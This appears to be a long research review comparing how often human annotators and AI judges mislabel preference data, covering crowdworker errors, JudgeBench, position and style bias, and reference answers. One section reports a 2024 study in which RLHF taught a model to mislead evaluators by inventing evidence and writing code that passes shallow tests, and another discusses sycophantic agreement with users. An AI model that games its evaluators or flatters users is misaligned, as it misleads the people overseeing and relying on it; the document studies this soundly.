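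Five crowdworkers judged which response in each pair was better, giving 1,330 comparisons. They had passed two rounds of screening, but the researchers told them not to check facts with outside sources. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability the model Claude 2 gave to each one being true. The crowdworkers usually chose the truthful response, but less reliably at the harder levels. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Understanding* (2023), the average crowdworker chose the false response more than 35% of the time at the hardest level. Combining several people's choices reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

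This test was demanding because the responses were deliberately deceptive and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. Few responses in ordinary data come from a model trying to deceive. But the crowdworkers also saw a correct explanation every time, which annotators often lack in practice. Some of the 35% may also be errors in the answer key. The hardest level includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is arguably true, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

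The same team tested whether annotators prefer responses that agree with the user, using hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preference labels from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

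A response can agree with a user and still be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) took this into account in a new analysis of hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement is therefore weaker evidence of error than the 2023 analysis suggested.

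Sharma's crowdworkers judged replies to someone else's false belief. A person who holds the belief may be more likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and trusted sycophantic models more. This is a particular concern for public voting sites, where the person who asks the question also picks the winning response.

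### Three minutes for a long text, ten for a program

The highest error rates come from an experiment with strict time limits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgment before and after training a language model with a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run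 it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

| Task and source of reward | Errors before training | Errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
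| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators' overall error rate depends partly on how often the model is right, so these columns better measure whether they catch mistakes.

The evaluators did only slightly better than the 50% error rate of a coin toss before the model was trained, and in one condition they did worse than that afterwards. This is less surprising given that they had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) takes most people about 15 minutes to read. They used the full three minutes, and a correct decision earned them $3 instead of $1.50, so lack of motivation probably isn't the main explanation. They mostly had to rely on the model's argument,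 and after training the model was better at inventing evidence and keeping a false argument consistent.

The programmers had better means of checking, but they still accepted almost a third of the original model's wrong programs and almost half of the trained model's. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers designed the training reward to mimic this limited testing, and the trained model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Its programs were also less readable, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) but judged them less accurately.

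RLHF can therefore make annotators' occasional oversights systematic. If annotators tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will too, and training will favour responses that contain it. When Wen and colleagues trained with the true answers as the reward, the resulting model misled people far less often. Their study covered only small models, with about seven billion parameters, and two kinds of task, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to current systems.

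A confident mathematical solution, like code, can take more skill to check than to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, treats language models as more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions because the annotators may not be experts in every type of problem.

### Pay, effort and annotators who use AI

Commercial annotators also face time limits. In a survey of AI data workers by the CWA, an American trade union, more than half of those given time estimates for tasks felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Two thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting, which gives the rest a reason to hurry when tasks arrive. The union has an interest in reporting poor conditions, and its survey relied on workers' impressions and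 did not measure error rates.

When an interface makes errors even a little harder to report, annotators can let more of them through, even if their average accuracy improves. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned. Some only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more wrong labels through, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also changed fewer labels that were already right.

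Some crowdworkers barely attempt the task. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked annotators whether "they" referred to one person or several, and discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, citing inattention and poor quality. A preference dataset without similar checks would keep such labels.

Annotators can also save effort by asking a chatbot. The 2023 paper *Some crowdworkers are using ChatGPT to generate data* examined 46 summaries by 44 Mechanical Turk workers. A classifier gave 21 of the summaries at least a 50% chance of being written by ChatGPT, and 15 at least a 98% chance. The sample was small, and summarising is the kind of tedious writing people would want to hand to a chatbot.

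Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% did, which may mean that newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

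All of these figures concern written answers. A preference label takes only a click, so annotators have less reason to use a chatbot to avoid writing. They may still use one to avoid reading two long responses, and a click leaves no text that could reveal it. If an annotator copies a chatbot's choice, the "human" label is another AI judge's label. It may well be more accurate than the annotator's own choice would have been, but its agreement with other AI judges can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

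### Experts re-examine public votes

Voters on public sites usually have no time limit and can look things up. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena voters can choose a tie or "both are bad", and that they learn which models they compared only after voting. Attempts to recheck such votes have reached very different conclusions.

The most critical review comes from Surge AI, which examined 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable. Surge doesn't explain who reviewed the votes, how it selected them or how it counted ties. Without those details, the 52% is hard to interpret, since a coin toss would also disagree with about half of all votes for A or B.

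One of Surge's examples is easy to verify, though. The winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan has 117, so the voter preferred a response with a clear mistake. Surge also claims that voters spend two seconds skimming before they choose, but offers no measurements.

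Another arena, described in *RSI Arena* (2026), did check reading times in a four-day public vote at a research conference and online. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both responses, and removed all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. These and other filters left 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%). In a later round, 91% of votes passed, and voters got 161 of 167 attention checks right. Careless voting was common enough to matter, but most voters took long enough to read the responses. Many of them were probably AI researchers, so the general public may be less careful.

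Two specialist sites found their own votes fairly reliable. *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, checked 133 community votes and found 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but ambiguous and 12 incorrect, an error rate of 9% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 15%). For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience re-examined 470 coding conversations. They ran all the code, had up to ten minutes for each comparison and did not see the original votes. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

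These teams had an interest in finding their own data reliable, just as Surge had an interest in the opposite result. But they describe their methods in more detail, and their users were probably better informed than the average Arena visitor. BigCodeArena also lets users run the code before voting, which makes some mistakes obvious. Its experts recorded preferences rather than checking correctness, so agreement could be high even if everyone missed the same bugs.

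A preference for polished writing doesn't prove that an annotator chose the wrong answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, discusses an earlier attempt to adjust Arena's rankings for length and formatting. The adjustment changed the rankings, but it could not show whether style had biased the voters or was a sign of quality. A longer answer may win because it looks authoritative or because it contains an explanation the shorter one lacks. Finding out which requires checking the content, as Hosking's team did.

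### How much better are careful annotators?

The pronoun study supports the idea that better annotators, with more time and proper tools, would make fewer mistakes. Local students who piloted the task got 80.8% of labels right, while the reported costs imply that the crowdworkers, who called themselves experts in English, were right roughly 69% of the time. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and the crowdworkers $40.98, but the crowdworkers' cost rose to $93.33 after the researchers discarded the unusable work.

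Screening annotators may not be enough to make them accurate. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study of marking errors and other features in text, found that crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task made about as many mistakes as language models. Wen's evaluators were experienced and had a financial incentive to be accurate, but still did badly with three minutes per passage. The people who produced the answer key had no time limit, and the researchers treated their consensus as correct.

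None of the experiments by Hosking, Sharma and Wen varied training, pay, time and access to search one at a time, so the benefit of each is unknown. Time seems like the best thing to increase first when the task involves a long document, because even a skilled annotator can't check a passage they haven't read. For short factual claims, paying annotators for each search might help more, because Hosking's crowdworkers were already allowed to look things up and still missed most of the errors.

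## How often do AI judges prefer the wrong answer?

Answer keys can reveal mistakes by AI judges as well as by annotators. In 2024, a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the correct response in about half of a set of difficult pairs, while in 2026 the best judges did so in 93% of the same pairs. How often a judge errs depends largely on whether it could have answered the question itself. On some tasks, recent judges still score barely above 50%.

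### Building pairs that differ in correctness

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) labels responses by correctness instead of anyone's preference. The researchers started with hard questions that a program can mark: university-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers dropped questions that it always got right or always got wrong, and from the rest they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

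Using one model for both responses removes some shortcuts. If a strong model had written the correct response and a weak model the incorrect one, a judge could have done well just by recognising the better writer. If one of the two models had also been the judge, it might have favoured its own response. The researchers also removed responses that the automatic checker had rejected only for their formatting, because a judge could have spotted the odd format without checking the answer.

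Some evidence suggests that the paired responses do look alike. *JudgeProfile* asked AI judges to compare responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, showing each pair in both orders. When two judges chose the same winner, both gave a stable answer on about 30% of these comparisons across all 17 datasets, but on only 16% for JudgeBench. This would be expected if the responses differed little in style, though the judges may simply have been less reliable on hard questions.

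One weakness of the labels is that they depend on the final answer. A response can reach the right option through a bad argument, especially in a multiple-choice question. A judge that rejects such a response for its reasoning loses a point, even though a teacher might agree with the judge.

### From about half to 93%

Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order. The judge got credit if it chose the correct response both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Li and colleagues, who tested newer models in 2026, scored a single verdict per pair. They ran the reasoning models at low effort, so the models reasoned relatively little before answering.

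| Judge | Correct response chosen | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 50.9% | Both orders |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | 56.6% | Both orders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Both orders |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | Both orders |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | One order |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | One order |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | One order |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | One order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | One order |
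| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | One order |

GPT-4o, at 50.9%, did a little better than a judge that guessed again each time the order of the responses changed. Such a judge would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. Tan and colleagues describe 50.9% as no better than random guessing, which is true if the judge picks a response at random and sticks with it when the order changes.

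GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong response in 24 of the 350 pairs in the JEV study. With a sample of this size, its true error rate on similar pairs could be from about 5% to 10%, and some of the 24 may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

More reasoning before the verdict explains part of the improvement. The clearest evidence is o3-mini, which scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The model was the same each time, so greater knowledge can't explain the gain.

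Newer models might also have seen JudgeBench's questions during training, because the benchmark has been public since 2024. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 on two other sets they hadn't used to design their procedure. It scored 94.7% on 170 JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 88.2% on 400 pairs from another correctness benchmark called PPE. These sets have been public for about as long, so GPT-6 might have seen them too. The lower PPE score shows that 93% isn't a general accuracy rate.

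Judges are also likely to make more errors in practice because a model has trouble recognising its mistakes on the questions it sometimes gets wrong. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-6 scored 93.1% when judging answers by GPT-4o, a much weaker model. It would probably make more errors when comparing pairs of its own answers to questions it finds hard, which is closer to what a developer needs when training a new model.

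### Verdicts that change with the order

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour whichever response appears first, or whichever appears second. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking a judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs. It favoured whichever response came first in 30% of pairs and whichever came second in 5%. The test was demanding because the answers were so similar that a person would often have struggled to choose between them.

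The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and accept a winner only if it picks the same response both times. Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, while JudgeBench counted them as errors because one response in each pair was known to be correct.

The order in which the responses appear now has little effect on the strongest judges' verdicts. Li and colleagues found that swapping the responses changed GPT-6's verdict on 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs and 1.5% of pairs from RewardBench, an easier collection covering chat, safety and reasoning. Under the stricter 2024 scoring, GPT-6 would still score at least 92.3% on JudgeBench.

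Cheaper models can be much more sensitive to the order of the responses. GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever response came first on 83 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and whichever came second on another 16. It was right in only one of the two orders on each of these 99 pairs, so they contribute about 14 points to its one-order score of 64.0%. Under the 2024 rule it would have scored roughly 50%, about the same as GPT-4o. In *JudgeProfile*, the two smallest of 21 judges chose the second response about 80% of the time when comparing individual qualities, regardless of which response was there.

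An AI judge can choose the same response in both orders and still be wrong. GPT-6 changed its verdict when the responses were swapped on only about 3 JudgeBench pairs but was wrong on 24, so most of its errors were pairs where it chose the incorrect response both times. Checking both orders is an easy way to remove errors caused by response order, but it doesn't correct mistakes in mathematics or facts.

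### Able to solve a problem but unable to grade it

Reading the wrong answer can mislead an AI judge, even though judging seems easier than solving because the correct answer is one of only two options.

Zheng and colleagues give an example that needs only primary-school arithmetic. Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One response puts the total at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that they add up to $295 and judged the second response correct. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it gave the right answer, $280.

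A language model generates each word based on everything already in its input. When GPT-4 added up the subtotals as a judge, its input included the wrong total of $295, which probably influenced its sum, whereas without the responses it had no wrong total to copy.

The same study tested two remedies on ten mathematics questions. Two weak models had answered each question, and GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

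| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the responses with the default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem step by step, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the responses with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the reference answer itself, without seeing the responses, so the answer gave the judge no knowledge that the model lacked. The drop from 14 failures to 3 suggests that GPT-4 could solve most of these problems and misgraded them because it saw the wrong answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped less because the responses were still in view, and GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes in its own working. Twenty verdicts from a 2023 model can't give a useful error rate for current judges, but it still makes sense for a judge to solve the problem before comparing responses.

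Tan and colleagues asked four models both to answer JudgeBench's questions and to judge its pairs of responses. Each model's overall scores on the two tasks were usually close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. However, the results differed between mathematics and coding.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
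|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. A likely reason is that a judge who solves a mathematics problem can compare its final answer with those in the two responses. Writing a working program doesn't help in the same way, because another correct program can look completely different. To find a bug, the judge has to trace what someone else's code does. With only 42 coding pairs, the exact size of the coding gaps is uncertain, but they are large and in the same direction for all four models.

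This weakness was not permanent, since o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. In 2026, Li and colleagues found a related pattern in JEV, which returns a verdict without generating any text and so can't write out a calculation. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 where a judge could tell which response was better just by reading them, as with ordinary chat and refusals of harmful requests. It trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. JEV and GPT-6 also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less cleanly than the o3-mini results do.

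### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helps only if that answer is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. If the reference solutions shown to MT-Bench's human labellers included these 15, the mistakes could have misled both the labellers and the AI judge.

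The researchers then directly tested how a judge's knowledge affects its verdicts. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected solutions, and six models answered all 200. Three experts checked each response against its question's solution and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. They could use outside sources but not chatbots. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

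From the rest, they made 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response and had five of the models judge them. The judges worked without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's solution. Each judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each of four judges and the experts.

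| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Expert's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
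| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If GPT-4o never declared a tie, its kappa of 0.78 would mean it chose the correct response about 89% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean about 65%. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. As in the MT-Bench experiment, every judge did better with its own answer as a reference when it could answer the question. When it couldn't, the reference didn't help or made its judgments slightly worse.

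GPT-4o did worse at grading responses to questions it fails mostly because it lacked the answer, not because those questions are harder for any grader. The last column shows that its kappa on these questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 with an expert's solution, so the responses were not too confusing to grade. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B, given an expert's solution, can judge the same responses better than GPT-4o does without one.

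The last column is probably a little too favourable, because the experts graded with the same solutions as the judges, and a mistake in a solution could mislead both. Some pairs also included the judge's own response. Judges were more likely to mark their own incorrect responses as correct than those of other models, and the difference was largest when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. So the low scores on failed questions could reflect a preference for familiar wording as well as missing knowledge.

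A reference written by a model can also be useful. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, this time asking the judges to mark single responses. Averaged over the judges, kappa was 0.69 with the experts' solutions and 0.61 with GPT-4o solutions that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a solution that the researchers had edited to contain a mistake. A judge that follows a wrong reference will reject correct responses, although judges sometimes noticed the mistake and overruled the reference.

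The best of these 2024 models could answer only 68% of the finance questions. Newer judges can answer far more, which fits their higher JudgeBench scores. They are still likely to have difficulty judging responses to questions they can't answer, and it is hard to tell which questions those are if nobody has a verified solution.

### Wrong answers in elaborate prose

Crowdworkers often miss errors in confident, well-presented responses, and some AI judges do too. RM-Bench tests for this with a better and a worse answer to each prompt, both written in three styles from plain to elaborate. The two answers often differ subtly in content. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 and JEV on 500 of its prompts, which cover chat, safety, mathematics and code.

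GPT-6 chose the better answer 91.8% of the time when both answers had the same style and 90.1% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. Elaborate writing therefore lowered its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.2). The model was wrong on about one in ten of the pairs with mismatched styles, but most of those errors were probably due to the subtle content, since it made nearly as many when the styles matched.

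JEV fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, so style had a much larger effect on it. Its bias toward elaborate writing can also make it look like a better judge than it is. On chat prompts where the better answer was also the more elaborate one, JEV beat GPT-6 by 10.1 points. A test made up mostly of such pairs would therefore rank JEV above GPT-6, the more careful judge.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 had a wider gap between benchmarks, scoring 94.0% on RewardBench, above GPT-6's 92.5%, but only 70.6% on the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. A high score on ordinary preferences is therefore poor evidence that a reward model will choose correctly when style is misleading.

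Scores on the hard pairs also need to be compared with scores on the matched-style pairs. If the wrong answer is always the more elaborate one, a judge could score 100% by always choosing the plainer response. *JudgeProfile* gives reason to take this concern seriously. It kept each judge's comparisons of individual qualities fixed and tuned only the weight given to each quality. Several judges then matched the benchmark's labels almost perfectly on its RM-Bench sample, where the styles differed clearly. GPT-6 can't have relied on this shortcut in the JEV study, because it did slightly better when the styles matched.

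### Checking prose without a reference

The lowest scores in the JEV study come from a task in which judges read a single response to a general question, without a reference answer, and decided whether it contained a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement. Li and colleagues used 200 human-labeled responses from HaluEval, half of them containing hallucinations, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50%.

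JEV scored 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%. With only 200 responses, even GPT-5.4's score is within the range that guessing could produce. Yet on average, JEV gave its chosen verdicts a probability of 91%, GPT-4.1 mini 94% and GPT-5.4 96%. GPT-5.4 had judged well on JudgeBench, where it scored 90.9%. This test did not include GPT-6.

On some tasks, a judge's confidence helps predict whether its verdict is right. When GPT-6 gave its JudgeBench verdict a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 2.0% of the time. But on the HaluEval responses, JEV's confidence did not help predict which of its verdicts matched the labels.

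Li and colleagues conclude that none of the three judges is usable for prose without a reference. That is the safe conclusion for anyone choosing a judge. But the scores measure agreement with human labels that nobody rechecked for this experiment, so they don't show that the judges were wrong almost half the time. If the labels were right 57.5% of the time and the errors were independent, a judge that was right 90% of the time would score only 56%.

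The labels may be unreliable. A recheck of a different part of HaluEval, which uses short answers to factual questions, found that most of the labels that both JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed with were wrong. In other studies, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in longer responses. If the labels are close to random, that would explain why even confident verdicts matched them only about half the time.

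But the judges could easily be at fault too. They had to recognise false claims from memory, and a model that has learned a false claim as fact will confidently accept it. The same three judges agreed with HaluEval's labels on 69.0% to 69.8% of 400 summaries when they could compare each summary with its source document. Access to the source may have helped them, or the summaries may have had more accurate labels. Someone would have to fact-check the 200 general responses against outside sources to find out how much of the disagreement was the judges' fault.

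## Who does better when both are scored on the same items?

Only a few studies have given people and AI judges the same items and scored both against an independent standard. The AI judge beat ordinary crowdworkers in most of them, but results are mixed when the comparison is with more careful people. Nearly all the AI judges tested are from 2023 to 2025.

Few studies score both on the same items because doing so takes three sets of labels: the annotators', the judge's, and a trustworthy set to score them against, which is often the most expensive. Researchers usually skip the third set and treat the human labels as correct, so every disagreement counts as the judge's error. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, point out that this lets researchers find disagreements but not resolve them.

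Comparing error rates from separate studies is a poor substitute for scoring people and AI judges on the same items, because each rate depends on the items as much as on the labeller. The people who misjudged over 40% of answers about a long text had only three minutes for each, and GPT-6's 7% error rate on JudgeBench comes from a different task. Researchers also tend to pick items that one side finds hard, such as JudgeBench's questions or the deliberately persuasive misconceptions shown to crowdworkers.

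### Classifying sentences from scientific papers

The most detailed comparison tests text classification, not preferences between responses. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 415 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 3,177 sentence segments from the abstracts of 200 scholarly articles. They used the CODA-19 scheme, which has five labels: background, purpose, method, finding and other. All the articles were from 2022 or later, to keep them out of GPT-4's training data.

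The workers first had to pass a qualification task. They used one of two interfaces, and each segment received 20 labels through each interface, for a total of 127,080 labels. After every batch of 50 abstracts, the researchers reviewed the workers' labels and barred those who were doing badly. GPT-4 got the same written instructions and the full abstract, and the researchers took the majority label from five runs. Both were scored against the labels of one biomedical expert, a pathologist with an MD and a PhD who had helped develop the scheme and co-wrote the paper.

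The researchers tried eight ways of pooling the crowd's labels, first without GPT-4 and then with it added as one more worker. The crowd results in the table come from the more advanced interface and exclude labels from barred workers.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, majority vote | 49.0% |
| Crowd, best of the eight methods | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Computer science PhD student | 85.9% |
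| Crowd and GPT-4, second-best method | 87.0% |
| Crowd and GPT-4, best method | 87.5% |

GPT-4 beat the best crowd result by 2.1 points, or about 67 segments, a small but statistically significant difference. The comparison favoured the crowd because the researchers tried 48 combinations of interface, pooling method and rule for discarding labels, then chose the one that best matched the expert's labels, which someone labelling new data couldn't do. GPT-4 cost $122, compared with $4,508 for the crowd.

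The PhD student, who was the paper's first author, did better than GPT-4. The student knew the scheme well and was presumably more motivated than a worker earning about 30 cents an abstract, so the result is weak evidence of how crowdworkers would compare. It does show that a careful non-specialist could outperform GPT-4.

The expert's labels are open to dispute too. The first author examined 200 segments on which GPT-4 differed from the expert and attributed 41% of the differences to ambiguous text, compared with 32.5% of the differences between the best crowd result and the expert. Leaving out these cases would reduce GPT-4's error rate from 16.4% to about 10% and the crowd's from 18.5% to about 12%, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead.

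The exact percentages don't apply to preference labels, because a sentence segment is short, usually has one right category, and has no confident prose or attractive formatting to sway the labeller. But the choice of pooling method probably matters for preference labels too. Most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, when guessing among five categories would give 20%. A majority vote counted them all equally, while the most successful method, a simplified version of the Dawid–Skene model, gave reliable workers more weight. Depending on the method, researchers using the same labels could report that the crowd was right half the time or four fifths of the time. Preference datasets often rely on a simple majority or a single vote.

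Combining people with an AI judge could also help with preferences, if they make different mistakes. In this study, the best crowd labels identified 85% of the findings and GPT-4 identified 78%, while GPT-4 was better at recognising the other categories. But only two of the eight methods for combining the labels improved on GPT-4 alone, and only with the advanced interface. The combined labels averaged 74.4% accuracy across all eight methods, so adding the crowd usually made GPT-4's labels worse.

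### Choosing between true and false answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested preferences using answers with planted errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and the factual or language errors. They checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day, or with "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute playing.

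Comparing every pair of versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and 377 Mechanical Turk workers judged them all. Twenty people the researchers called experts judged a sample of 200. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which qualified them to judge the language more than the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results from the gap between two players' ratings. If the gap is d points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. The table below shows the approximate expected score of the accurate answer in each pair, calculated from their ratings with this formula. Answers are about 100 words long unless the table gives another length.

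| Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | One minor error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Fluent | Several minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Fluent | Several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Fluent, 50 words | Several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Poor grammar | Several major errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

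When the answers were similar in length and fluency, GPT-4 favoured the accurate one much more strongly than the crowd did. The crowd barely distinguished good advice from absurd advice. Crowdworkers called many ties, so their score of 59% doesn't mean they chose the absurd answer 41% of the time.

The AI judges look much worse in the last two rows, where the experts did better than both models. GPT-4 tended to prefer a longer answer with several minor errors to a short, accurate one, and fluent nonsense to sound advice in broken English. The experts' true lead may be larger, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so its rating had little chance to move from the starting value of 1,000.

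GPT-4 had often detected the false statements but given them too little weight. When Wu and Aji asked it to compare the answers on accuracy alone, the short accurate answer's expected score against the longer one with minor errors rose from 35% to 72%. With crowd annotators, the same change moved the score only from 41% to 40%. A clearer rubric can therefore correct some of an AI judge's wrong choices, but it won't help annotators who haven't checked the facts.

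GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage in spotting errors it wrote itself. Claude 1 had no such advantage and still did better than the crowd when length and fluency were equal, so that advantage can't explain the whole gap.

### Rechecking Chatbot Arena votes

Planted errors can be unusually blatant, so ordinary responses are also a useful test. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took 160 randomly selected battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two UC Berkeley graduate students judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. GPT-4 judged the same battles.

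| Labels compared | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and student 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena voter and student 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 and student 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and student 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Student 1 and student 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Averaged over the two students, GPT-4 did 4 to 5 points better than the voters on the Llama battles and slightly worse on the GPT-3.5 battles. There are too few comparisons for either difference to show convincingly that one source was better. The figures also measure agreement rather than accuracy.

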